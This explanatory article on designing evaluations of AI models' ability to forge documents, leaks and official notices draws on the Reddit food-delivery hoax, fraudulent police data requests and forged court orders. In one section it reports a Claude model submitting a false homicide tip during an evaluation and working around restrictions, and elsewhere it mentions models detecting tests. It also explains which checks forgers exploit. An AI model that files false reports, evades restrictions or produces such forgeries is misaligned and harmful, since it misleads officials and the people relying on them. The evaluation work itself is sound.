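# Evaluating whether AI models can fabricate documents, leaks and notices that make decision-makers act

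## Fabrications made to trigger action, and what an evaluation of them measures

A fabrication evaluation tests whether an AI model can produce a false document, leak, message or official notice that a particular decision-maker would take as genuine and act on. The decision-maker might be a regulator who can halt the sale of a product, an editor who can publish a story, or a records officer who can release personal data. It is one kind of capability evaluation, in which AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers try to find out what people could do with a model, ideally before its public release. Few published evaluations test this ability specifically. Most of the evidence comes from related research on phishing, persuasion and how officials respond to messages from strangers, and from a few real cases. One of the best documented began on the discussion site Reddit on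 2 January 2026.

### The food-delivery hoax

An anonymous user called Trowaway_whistleblow claimed to be a software engineer about to leave a large, unnamed food-delivery company. The user alleged that the company slowed ordinary deliveries so that paid priority orders would look faster, gave each driver a hidden "desperation score", and withheld better-paid orders from drivers who would work for less. The user also claimed to be writing on a burner laptop from a public library. Pringle (2026), in *DoorDash’s CEO blasts ‘appalling’ claim*, repeated this detail along with the other allegations.

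Many readers believed the post. It collected over 87,000 upvotes on Reddit and more than 36 million views on X, according to Axios' *DoorDash responds to AI hoax*. Jones (2026), in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction*, reported that some news outlets also lent it credibility. The accusations fitted what people already knew about the industry. Engadget's *Viral Reddit post critical of food delivery apps may have been AI-generated* (2026) pointed to real pay schemes that had used customers' tips to subsidise drivers' base pay.

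Casey Newton, founder of the technology newsletter Platformer, wrote to the poster to ask for proof of identity, and he recounts what followed in *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. The poster first sent a photograph of what looked like an Uber Eats employee badge. The next morning, the poster sent an 18-page paper, dated October 2024 and watermarked "Confidential" on every page, that purported to come from a behavioural economics division at Uber. Most of it described the system behind the desperation score, with charts, diagrams and formulas. It also backed up every other charge in the post, including those unrelated to the score, and proposed listening to drivers through their phones to judge their mood. Newton admits that the paper fooled him at first. It resembled AI papers he had read and "perhaps half-understood".

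The sender told Newton that other reporters also had the paper, and asked when he would publish. A reporter at Hard Reset, another publication, exchanged messages with the sender too. Pixel Envy's *A Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an A.I. Scam* quotes that reporter, who concluded that the sender meant to defame Uber Eats and hoped some journalist would print a libellous "scoop". Alexios Mantzarlis, who co-writes a newsletter on digital deception, told Newton he assumed it was a prank. Both explanations of the motive are guesses, but the sender was clearly asking Newton to publish.

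Ordinary reporting mostly exposed the hoax. Newton asked whether any current or former colleague could help him understand the paper, and the sender answered "Not really". Newton then uploaded the badge to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which can detect a watermark that Google embeds in images its models make. According to its reply, Google's AI had generated or edited most or all of the picture. When Newton asked for a name and a LinkedIn profile, the sender said goodbye and deleted the account a few hours later. A former engineer at a ride-hailing company later read the paper for Newton and found various mistakes. The engineer explained that companies write up their experiments in narrow documents and do not put sinister plans in writing. The Verge, a technology news site, also received a badge, and Engadget noted that it read "Uber Eats" instead of the expected "Uber". The Verge's reporters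 also ran the 586-word post through several AI detectors, according to Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*. Detectors that judge text by its style make many mistakes, so the watermark and the sender's failure to offer a colleague are better evidence.

Newton writes that he nearly fell for it because such a document would have seemed highly credible for most of his career, largely because of the time needed to put it together. It seemed unlikely that anyone would write 18 technical pages just to troll a reporter. A model can now produce the paper in minutes and the badge in seconds, so apparent effort is no longer evidence that a document is real. Newton adds that no good reporter would have published on the strength of one document and an unknown source, though plenty would have spent time looking into it. Newsrooms do not always meet that standard. Global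 Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, from November 2026, describes outlets that fell for cleverly packaged fake writers and sources.

The case illustrates most of the terms that an evaluation needs. The badge and the paper are each a *fabrication*, a false document, leak, message or notice that someone presents as genuine. Newton was a *target*, the person or office whose decision the maker wants to change. The *target action* is the step the maker hopes to cause, here publishing a story. *Tailoring* means fitting a fabrication to what its target already believes, can check and needs to see before acting. The sender did some tailoring, since the paper alluded to Greyball, a tool that Uber really had used to hide from regulators, and the story was the kind that Platformer exists to cover. But the sender tailored the paper to journalists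 in general and hardly at all to Newton. Several journalists received the same paper, and the sender had no answer ready for a question any of them would ask, which was who else could confirm it.

### Neighbouring abilities

Most disinformation isn't aimed at a particular decision-maker. In November 2026 a picture of a supposed Homeland Security Investigations memo about Apple devices went viral; four online detectors rated it very likely AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated Image Shows Homeland Security Investigations Memo On Apple iOS 27* (2026). The picture looked like an official document, but its audience was anyone scrolling past, and no particular official had to decide anything. Such a fabrication succeeds if it spreads widely or shifts public opinion, whereas the paper sent to Newton had to convince one reader. The food-delivery hoax included both kinds: a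 public post for the crowd and private documents for the press. Results from testing one kind are weak evidence about the other.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines persuasion as an intentional effort to influence another party's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This covers both open argument and manipulation, which exploits the other party's reasoning covertly, for example by inducing false beliefs. Under that definition a fabrication is a form of manipulation, but it demands different work from persuasion in conversation. A persuader in a conversation can answer objections as they come up, whereas a forged notice has to convince without further explanation, and its reader may compare it with real notices, show it to a colleague or ring the office that supposedly issued it. The paper adapts nine published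 persuasion tests, none of which requires forging a document. Their tasks range from writing a text in favour of a debating position to playing a con artist who asks for donations.

The sender of the hoax needed both skills and was worse at conversation. Newton noticed frequent spelling mistakes in the chat that were absent from the original post. A test that grades only the document would miss both that weakness and the improvement if a model wrote the chat messages too.

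A model can also spread falsehoods without anyone intending it. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) reports two such errors after an attack on a train near Huntingdon in England in 2025. The chatbot Grok told users that an AI-generated image of an injured man in a carriage appeared to be a genuine photo, and an AI overview in Google Lens attributed the same image to a BBC news report. Mistakes like these can help a fabrication spread, but they are reliability failures and need different tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing AI-generated content for fraud and scams as malicious use and reliability problems as malfunctions.

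### Ability, willingness and comparison

*Capability* is what a model can produce when someone draws out its full ability with suitable instructions, tools and settings, a process evaluators call *elicitation*. *Propensity* is how often a model does something without being told to. The hoax is evidence only about capability, because a person chose to have the badge made. To study propensity, a researcher would have to give a model an innocent task and see whether the model ever forged a memo to complete it.

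A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from a capability. Google's watermark is one. It didn't stop the sender from making the badge, but it helped Newton expose the badge as fake.

Judging whether the model made a difference requires a *baseline*, a comparison condition such as what the same person could have managed without generative AI. *Uplift* is the improvement over that baseline in results, in the time and money required, or in volume. People forged documents effectively before language models existed. Newton recalls the forged papers about George W. Bush's National Guard service that reached American television in 2004, and the phony emails that Russian military intelligence mixed with authentic ones in a leak two days before the final vote of the 2017 French presidential election. Compared with those forgeries, the hoax shows a large saving of time, if Newton is right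 about the minutes and seconds. It shows no uplift in results, because Newton did not publish. Mantzarlis worries about uplift in volume, and expects hoaxers to bog reporters down with evidence just credible enough to need checking.

A *threshold* is a level of measured capability or risk at which a developer commits to further assessment or to safeguards. For forged leaks, a developer might set it where an amateur with a model deceives newsrooms as well as a skilled forger without one. Developers have already applied similar reasoning to biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

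When a model refuses to write a forged notice, the evaluator learns how that version of the model responded to that request, but very little about what it could have written. The persuasion tests show how much a model's response can differ from its ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran their nine tests on fifteen models and scored every refused attempt as zero. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but in the bottom two on all three of the reliable manipulation tests. It refused every round of one of those three, a game in which a model must get its partner to say a codeword without the partner noticing.

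Refusal can also be hard to spot. One test asked fifteen models to write a paragraph in support of a false factual claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did argue for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across the models. Models that declined more often, either openly or by correcting the claim, tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.81). These percentages do not carry over to forged documents, because the reader was another language model, the texts were single paragraphs, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have complied mostly on the easier claims. But evaluators of forged documents face the same choice about how to score refusals. Counting them as zero measures how the model performs for its users, while leaving them out comes closer to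 measuring its capability, so a single score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which rule produced it.

Another reason to distrust a low score is that models have become better at telling a test from real use. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Looking genuine and causing action

Even with the model's best work, asking a panel whether a document looks real is not enough to show whether it would make a decision-maker act. The target may not act on a document that looks perfect, or may act on a poor one because they are in a hurry or have a rule to follow.

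Whether a forged document looks real depends on who inspects it and with what tools. In *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, Vinogradov (2026) tested publicly accessible image models and found that they could imitate the surface of an identity document but not its structural and forensic features. Newton's badge similarly looked plausible on a phone screen, but one upload exposed it. Vinogradov's finding may not last, because image models improve quickly.

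A fabrication can prompt action whether or not people believe it. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture that seemed to show major damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail stopped services across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, and 32 services ran late, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). It is not clear that anyone at Network Rail believed the picture. Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025) records the explanation the rail minister, Lord Hendy, gave Parliament, which was that staff treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public, and held trains while they checked the facts. In *How AI hoaxes could move markets*, Oxley describes the episode as an emerging threat, different from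 the long political influence campaigns that people usually associate with disinformation.

The railway acted and Newton did not because they faced different losses from being wrong. If *p* is the probability the target gives to a report being true, *L* is the loss from ignoring a true report, and *C* is the loss from acting on a false one, then acting is the better bet when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If running a train onto a broken bridge would do 999 times as much harm as a needless stop, more than a one-in-a-thousand chance that the picture is real is enough to justify stopping the trains. If printing a libel would do an editor nine times as much harm as missing a scoop, the editor should be more than 90% sure before publishing. These figures are invented, but the asymmetry is real, and a forger who understands it will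 look for targets whose duty is to act first. A forger can also use time pressure to cut short the checks that would have lowered *p*, as the sender tried to do with Newton by mentioning the other reporters.

A fabrication can prompt some actions even if the decision-maker does not believe it. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, publicly denied the Reddit post on 3 January, although the post had not named the company. DoorDash's head of corporate affairs later told Axios that the company would have responded the same way had it known the post was AI-generated, because millions of people were reading it.

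An evaluation therefore needs two measurements. The *acceptance rate* is the share of documents that judges take to be genuine, which evaluators should report separately for fabricated and genuine documents. The *action rate* is the share of recipients who take the target action. Neither can replace the other. The action rate can also depend so heavily on the target's rules that it reveals almost nothing about the model. A railway that stops trains for any report of a broken bridge will stop them whether the fabricated picture is crude or flawless, so every model would get the same high score. Every model would score zero if the target were a newsroom that never publishes a story based on a single anonymous document.

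## Turning a threat scenario into a test task

An evaluator has to specify the scenario before testing, because the target's rules can determine the result whatever the model writes. "Can this model forge an official notice?" is too vague, since the same notice might persuade a clerk who has ten minutes and no one to call, but not a lawyer who has a week.

A usable scenario specifies six things: the actor and their resources, the target's role, the action the actor wants the target to take, the channel through which the fabrication arrives, the checks the target could make, and the loss if the target acts. The model appears only in the first, as one of the actor's resources. The rest describe people and institutions, and an evaluator who leaves them vague will fill them in by accident, probably with whatever is easiest to test.

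A taskforce of the European AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the rules for general-purpose AI models, took up this problem at a meeting in March 2026, where the approach was that evaluation settings should reflect risk scenarios. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that tests AI models, suggested sorting the scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to a model's output. One such context is AI-generated content that someone disseminates. A forged notice belongs there because its target reads the document and never talks to the model. But the category is too broad to serve as a scenario by itself, since it also includes the viral picture of a Homeland Security memo, which had no particular target.

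### Starting from documented abuse

The easiest way to avoid a far-fetched scenario is to start from something people have already done. Fraudulent emergency data requests are a good example, because the public record covers nearly all six items. Police use an emergency data request to get customer information from a company immediately, without the extra review that normally checks whether a request is legitimate. The FBI warned private companies in a notice, *Easy Access to Information for Conducting Fraudulent Emergency Data Requests* (2024), that criminals were sending fake requests from hacked police email accounts, and Krebs on Security (2024), a news site about computer crime, reported the warning. The target is whoever answers police requests at a technology company, the target action is releasing a customer's personal details, and the loss falls mostly on the customer.

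The notice also gives some idea of the actor's resources. In August 2023 one criminal was charging $100 to teach people how to get data on any social media account this way. A year later another was selling government email credentials and offering buyers real, stolen subpoenas. Both were advertising, so they may have exaggerated. The FBI doesn't estimate how many requests succeed. The only outcome it describes is that PayPal denied a request that cited a child-trafficking investigation and included a case number and a legal code.

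The FBI recommends that companies receiving such requests look for doctored signatures and logos, check that the legal codes fit the country that supposedly sent the request, and contact both the sender and the originating authority. If the sender's mailbox is stolen, a reply reaches the criminal, so the useful check is to call the authority on a number the company has found itself. The scenario should therefore state whether the target can make that call.

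The task should also state whether the actor has access to a real police email account and a genuine subpoena to copy. A message from a real account needs only a passable document attached, and an actor who can buy a genuine subpoena has less need of a model. Every model may therefore score roughly the same on a test that grants the actor both. Removing them makes success depend more on the quality of the document, so the test will distinguish strong models from weak ones, but it will then describe a different and perhaps rarer crime.

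Forged court orders depend more on the document itself. Google removes links from its search results in response to court orders, and some people have sent it fake ones. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, learned of a few in the summer of 2016 and searched for more in Lumen, a public database of about eleven million takedown requests. Harvard Law School's *Shedding light on fraudulent takedown notices* reports that the problem was larger than anyone had understood. Reason's *CBS News Story on Forged Court Orders Aimed at Vanishing Posts* quotes an interviewer asking how links that someone had received $7,500 to remove had ended up in a fake court order.

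In this scenario, the request arrives through a web form. Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders* asks for the address of each page, the exact text that violates the order and the part of the order that requires removal. An evaluator can copy such a form closely. The decisive check is also easy to specify, because a reviewer can compare the order with the court's own records. Google may pass details of the requests it receives to Lumen, so outsiders might catch a forgery later, although the links may be gone by then. Volokh wrote on his blog at the magazine Reason that he later became a target himself, when someone claimed to own his article on these schemes in a copyright notice sent to Google. Google apparently saw that the claim was unfounded.

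A case from California is harder to use, because people dispute most of the facts that an evaluator would need. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, when most agenda items attract fewer than ten. In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* is a reprint of that story, and its headline goes further than the text, which concedes that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's chief executive has since denied using AI in this campaign at all, according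 to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

No one knows how many of the emails were fake, either. Some looked suspicious. Several came from a single CiviClick address under different people's names, and one thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. Takemura reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders and heard back from five. Two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, which they almost certainly weren't, the share of supposed senders who had never agreed to a letter could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

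The emails' effect on the vote is also uncertain. Planning Magazine reported that they swayed the board, and agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times much the same. But a US attorney had also threatened the board with a legal challenge, almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the meeting to argue for or against them. If the emails did tip the vote, they blocked rules that the agency had estimated would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

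People can easily blame AI too quickly in cases like this. The Los Angeles Times had to correct a commentary that accused a Bay Area group of using AI to oppose clean-air rules, according to the Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*. The group had hired a company that advertises its use of AI, but said its own campaign used none.

The California case is still useful for designing a test because it is about volume. Each letter only had to convince the board that one more resident objected. If there was a fabrication, it was the appearance that thousands of people had chosen to write. A test of that threat would measure whether a model can produce thousands of letters that staff don't recognise as the work of one campaign. A model could do well on that test and still be bad at forging a single court order.

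Scenarios drawn from past abuse reflect what was easy at the time. Volokh's forgers worked before language models could draft a plausible order. An evaluator who copies only old cases will miss schemes that used to take too long to be worth trying, such as forging an 18-page technical paper, as in the food-delivery hoax.

### When no person intends the deception

People were behind all of these schemes, but a model can also send a false message to an official body without being asked to deceive anyone. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. Its task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website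 received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police, who run the site to gather tips on open homicide cases, learned of the false one only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Here the target is a detective and the target action would have been following up a lead, but no human planned the deception. The test would therefore measure the model's propensity to deceive, and how convincing the tip sounds hardly matters. An evaluator would give the model innocent work in which it comes across similar forms, and count how often it submits something false. One incident isn't enough to calculate a rate, because the evaluator would also need to know how many similar forms the model came across and left alone.

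Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The company considers most of them examples of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. From the press accounts, the Philadelphia tip looks simpler than that, because the page had a form for submitting tips and the model's task was to do the kind of thing the page was for.

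*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. According to a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the company also thinks that some of the failures in those evaluations might not have happened if the tasks had stated their targets, permitted actions and network limits. Anthropic adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so clear instructions can't be the only defence. The danger is greater in a fabrication evaluation because the model is producing convincing false documents on purpose, and with a live connection it could cause the event that the evaluators wanted to study. The task should tell the model to save its work to a file, and the test environment should give it no way to send that file.

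### A recall notice as a worked example

Suppose that a safety agency sends a maker of electric kettles a notice that one of its products can overheat, and that the notice is a forgery. The target action is halting the product line. Both the agency and the company are invented, so that no real official's name ends up on a forgery. The six items might look like this:

- **Actor:** one person who wants a competitor's kettles off the shelves for a while. They have ordinary office skills, a consumer AI subscription and one working day, but no stolen accounts and no inside knowledge of the agency.
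- **Target:** the quality manager on duty, who can stop the line without asking anyone.
- **Target action:** stopping the line before confirming that the notice is real.
- **Channel:** an ordinary email from outside the company.
- **Checks:** the agency's public list of recalls, its switchboard, and a colleague in the legal department.
- **Loss:** four hours of lost production at $50,000 an hour, or $200,000, before somebody discovers the fraud.

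The model receives a description of the agency and a few of its published notices, all of which such an actor could find. It then has to write the forged notice and the email that carries it. The food-delivery hoax failed when a reporter asked a follow-up question, so the task should probably let the manager send one reply and have the model answer it.

A real quality manager would have seen the regulator's genuine notices before and would have some feeling for how it writes, but participants have no experience with an invented agency. The evaluator has to supply that background by giving participants genuine notices to study in advance, a searchable list of recalls and a person to answer the telephone. Without it, the test measures how people react to a notice from an unfamiliar agency, and they might be more trusting or more suspicious than the real target.

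Once the evaluator has written down the base case, they can change one item at a time. If the actor gets a hacked agency mailbox, the scenario starts to resemble the emergency data requests. If company policy is to stop first and check afterwards, it resembles the Lancaster railway bridge case. Comparing the versions shows how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the setting.

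### From the scenario to an expected loss

A forged notice has to get through several steps before it does any damage, and a test may cover only one or two of them. Multiplying the steps together makes it easier to see what is missing:

> expected loss = attempts × P(reaches target) × P(accepted as genuine, given that it arrives) × P(acts before checking, given acceptance) × loss per action

This calculation is bookkeeping, and nobody has validated it as a model of risk. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the kettle company's rival hires someone to send 40 notices to different plants. Half get past the spam filter, managers accept 30% of those, and 10% of the managers who accept a notice stop the line before checking. If each stoppage costs $200,000, the expected loss is 40 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $120,000. A better model that raises acceptance to 60% doubles the loss to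 $240,000. If the company then requires a telephone call before anyone stops the line, and only 1% of managers who accept a notice ignore the rule, the loss falls to $24,000 even with the better model.

A test of the model can measure some of the factors much better than others.

| Factor | What it depends on | What a test of the model can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The actor's time, money and persistence | The time and cost per document, which limit the number of attempts |
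| P(reaches target) | Accounts, spam filters, mailroom procedures | Very little, unless the test includes a realistic filter |
| P(accepted, given arrival) | The document, the reader, the available checks | Most of it, but only for the kind of reader in the test |
| P(acts before checking, given acceptance) | The target's rules and time pressure | Part of it, if people play the target under realistic rules |
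| Loss per action | The target's business | Nothing |

The gaps matter less when the evaluator is comparing two conditions. If the spam filter, the company's rules and the cost of a stopped line are the same with and without the model, those factors cancel out, and the ratio of the expected losses depends only on what the model changes. In the example, doubling the acceptance rate doubles the expected loss, whether a stopped line costs $200,000 or $2 million. An evaluator can therefore estimate relative risk without knowing the absolute risk. A developer deciding whether the danger is large enough to justify an expensive safeguard still needs the absolute figure, which requires estimating the rest of the chain.

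The formula also leaves out targets who act without believing the fabrication. To include them, let *a* be the probability that the target accepts a fabrication that arrives, *b* the probability that a target who accepts it acts before checking, and *d* the probability that a target who does not accept it acts before checking. The chance that an arriving fabrication leads to action is then *ab* + (1 − *a*)*d*. For a cautious railway, *b* might be 1 and *d* might be 0.95. A crude picture that convinces 10% of controllers would then stop the trains 95.5% of the time, and an excellent one that convinces 90% would stop them 99.5% of the time, a difference of only 4 percentage points. Forgery quality matters more for the kettle company, as long as *d* is close to zero, meaning that a manager who doubts a notice nearly always phones to check it before acting.

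Multiplying by the number of attempts assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success. That is reasonable for notices to 40 plants whose managers don't talk to each other, but not for 40 notices to the same plant, because the manager will be on guard once the first forgery is discovered. The assumption fails for the Californian emails, where the board made one decision in response to all of them. That campaign should count as a single attempt, with the number of emails as one of its features. The formula also ignores the effort of checking, which can be considerable if forged notices become so common that a company has to ring the agency about every one.

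### Drawing out what the model can do

The acceptance rate in the formula should reflect the model's best performance, or at least the best that the assumed actor could get from it. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers who sign it to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Their methods must match both the capabilities of potential misusers and the way people will use the model.

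These two demands can conflict. The kettle company's enemy has office skills and one day, while state-of-the-art elicitation might take a team of engineers several weeks. It makes sense to run both. A setup that copies the assumed actor estimates the present risk of that scenario, and the strongest setup evaluators can manage gives a rough ceiling. A large gap between the two is a warning, because better tools and instructions tend to spread from specialists to amateurs, possibly within a year.

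The model's tools should also match the scenario. An official notice has a letterhead, a layout and usually a signature or seal, so a test limited to plain text does not measure whether a model can fabricate the whole document. The evaluator should allow image generation, document editing and web search if the assumed actor would have them, but should confine searches to a stored copy of the relevant pages. The system under test is therefore the model plus its tools, and results may change when either one does.

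Giving models several attempts at a test is standard practice in other fields. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reported results over five tries on a virology test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI used 12 tries on hacking challenges for GPT-5, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 on its cybersecurity tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each try succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*. A model with a 20% chance of success on each try therefore has about a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five.

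That arithmetic doesn't fully apply to forgery. In a hacking challenge, the attacker knows at once whether a try has worked and can discard the failures. A forger with five drafts of a recall notice has to choose one before sending it, without knowing which would have fooled the manager. Choosing at random leaves the chance of success at 20%. A forger who could always spot the best draft would reach 67%, and a real forger's chance would fall somewhere in between, depending on how well they know the agency's paperwork. So the evaluator has to decide who picks the draft. If an expert on the research team does it, the test gives the assumed actor expert help that the scenario didn't include.

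Because refusals hide capability, some developers test unreleased "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse. Anthropic reported using them in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside evaluators can use these versions only if the developer provides them. Evaluators without access should report the refusal rate alongside the acceptance rate and describe the result as a lower bound on capability.

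Developers' reporting of this is patchy. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 mentioned custom training, tools and prompting, but did not specify which evaluations used which technique. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its comparison covers models from 2025, and the methods it lists come from tests of weapons knowledge, hacking, AI research and alignment, none of which involved forging a document. A fabrication evaluation needs at least as much detail: the model version, the tools, the time allowed, the number of drafts, how much a person edited them and who chose the one to send. If managers accept 40% of the forged recall notices, it matters a great deal whether they read first drafts or the best of ten, tidied up by a professional designer.

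## Judging whether a fabrication looks genuine

A realism test has to mix fabrications with genuine documents, without telling the judges which is which, so that the acceptance rates for the two can be compared. If quality managers accept 40% of forged recall notices but 80% of real ones, they can often tell the difference, which is a poor result for the model. The same 40% would be a good result if they accepted only 40% of the real notices too, because they couldn't tell the two apart.

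### Running a blind test

Max Weiss's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes an early test of this kind. In October 2019 the US government was taking public comments on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on comments people had sent about similar plans in 17 other states. Weiss read about 2,000 of the comments the model generated, picked the best 1,001 and submitted them through the official website, where they made up 55% of all the comments the agency received. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency and withdrew them.

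For the realism test, Weiss randomly selected 50 of the machine-written comments and 50 of the others, all under 500 characters so that length wouldn't give the answer away. Each of 108 online workers judged 20 of them. They were right 49.63% of the time, about the same as guessing.

A test of forged recall notices would follow similar steps. The genuine notices should resemble the forged ones in everything except their origin, which is hard to achieve. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared 935 receipts made by OpenAI's GPT-4o with 300 real ones, but the fakes came mostly from North American shops and the real ones from a wider range of countries. A judge could classify some of them correctly from the shop's address alone. In the kettle example, the evaluator could make the invented agency's "genuine" notices by adapting real ones from existing regulators. The evaluator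 should then put the forged notices through the same software and save them in the same file format, because otherwise the judges may learn to spot the evaluator's editing.

Showing judges notices in random order, half genuine and half forged, gives a precise comparison for a given number of documents, although it is nothing like a normal day's post. Some researchers show documents side by side instead. In *ExtractBench Pro* (2026), a set of synthetic documents for testing software that extracts data from paperwork, six volunteers tried to pick which of two pages a real customer had sent. They succeeded 37.9% of the time, which the paper treats as a sign of realism because guessing would give 50%. But the volunteers could also decline to answer, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether they were wrong about the remaining pairs or declined most of them. Pairs also let judges compare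 the forgery with the real notice, which a quality manager can never do because nobody sends both.

The judges should be people who do the target's job, but few published tests use such judges. In one that does, *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people with experience of reviewing loan applications. AI agents had turned one person's 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms into 134 files for three fictitious applicants. The reviewers knew they were taking part in research, but not that anyone had altered the files. They returned 132 verdicts and marked 115 of the files as clear.

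This result gives lenders only limited reason for alarm. Every file was a forgery, so nobody knows how many genuine files the same reviewers would have cleared. There were also only three reviewers, and the researchers work for a company that sells document-fraud detection.

Whoever runs the session shouldn't know which notices are forged either, in case they give it away. The test should include any clues the model left in a file, but none left by the evaluator. In the loan study, some payslips still had the original account holder's name in their bookmarks. This was a fair clue because the forging process left it there, though no reviewer mentioned it.

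A test using recall notices should ask whether the agency issued each notice, not whether AI made it. A real agency may use AI to draft its notices, and people can forge one without AI. Weiss asked whether a bot or a human had written each comment, and most later tests also ask whether AI made the item.

Each judge should give a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected all three from 136 members of the public, who looked at real and AI-generated photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. Accuracy rose from about 30% for answers rated 2 out of 7 for confidence to 82% for those rated 7. Confidence matters to a forger because a manager who accepts a notice but isn't sure of it may still call the agency.

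Checking a judge's reasons shows whether a correct verdict was luck. Ren and colleagues compared each objection with the original documents and found that in 14 of the 17 cases where a judge doubted a document, the judge cited something the editing had changed. In seven of those 14, the judge also objected that transactions looked cropped or backgrounds looked inconsistent, though the genuine statements looked exactly the same.

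Finally, the evaluator should report how far the judges agree with one another, after allowing for luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two managers each accept 70% of the notices, they will agree on 58% of them by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. Low agreement means that the forger's success depends heavily on who is on duty. Managers can also agree closely and still be wrong, because a good forgery can fool all of them.

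### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates a judge's ability from their general level of suspicion. Imagine that every notice makes some impression of being genuine. Real notices make a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader accepts anything above a personal cut-off. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

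> d′ = z(acceptance rate of genuine documents) − z(acceptance rate of fabrications)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. If d′ is 0, the judges can't tell the two kinds apart, so a forger wants a low d′.

If managers accept 80% of genuine notices and 40% of forged ones, d′ is 0.842 + 0.253, or about 1.10. If they accept 70% of the forgeries from a better model, d′ falls to 0.842 − 0.524, or about 0.32. In a side-by-side test, where judges see one genuine and one forged notice and must say which is which, judges with these d′ values would be right about 78% and 59% of the time.

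The formula assumes that impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread for both groups, which is only roughly true. It also fails if judges accept all or none of the documents in either group, because z is then infinite. This is usually fixed by adding half a document to each count. d′ is also imprecise in small tests. With 50 verdicts on genuine notices and 50 on forged ones, a measured value of 1.10 has a margin of error of about ±0.5, even if the verdicts are independent.

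In Weiss's test, the workers judged 66.7% of the human comments and 68.9% of the machine-written ones to be human. That gives a d′ of about −0.06, so they were guessing. Participants in Tan and colleagues' test could tell fake images from real ones to some extent. They identified 48.5% of the fakes made by Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, which gives a d′ of about 0.33. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but that figure doesn't account for how often participants called real photographs fake.

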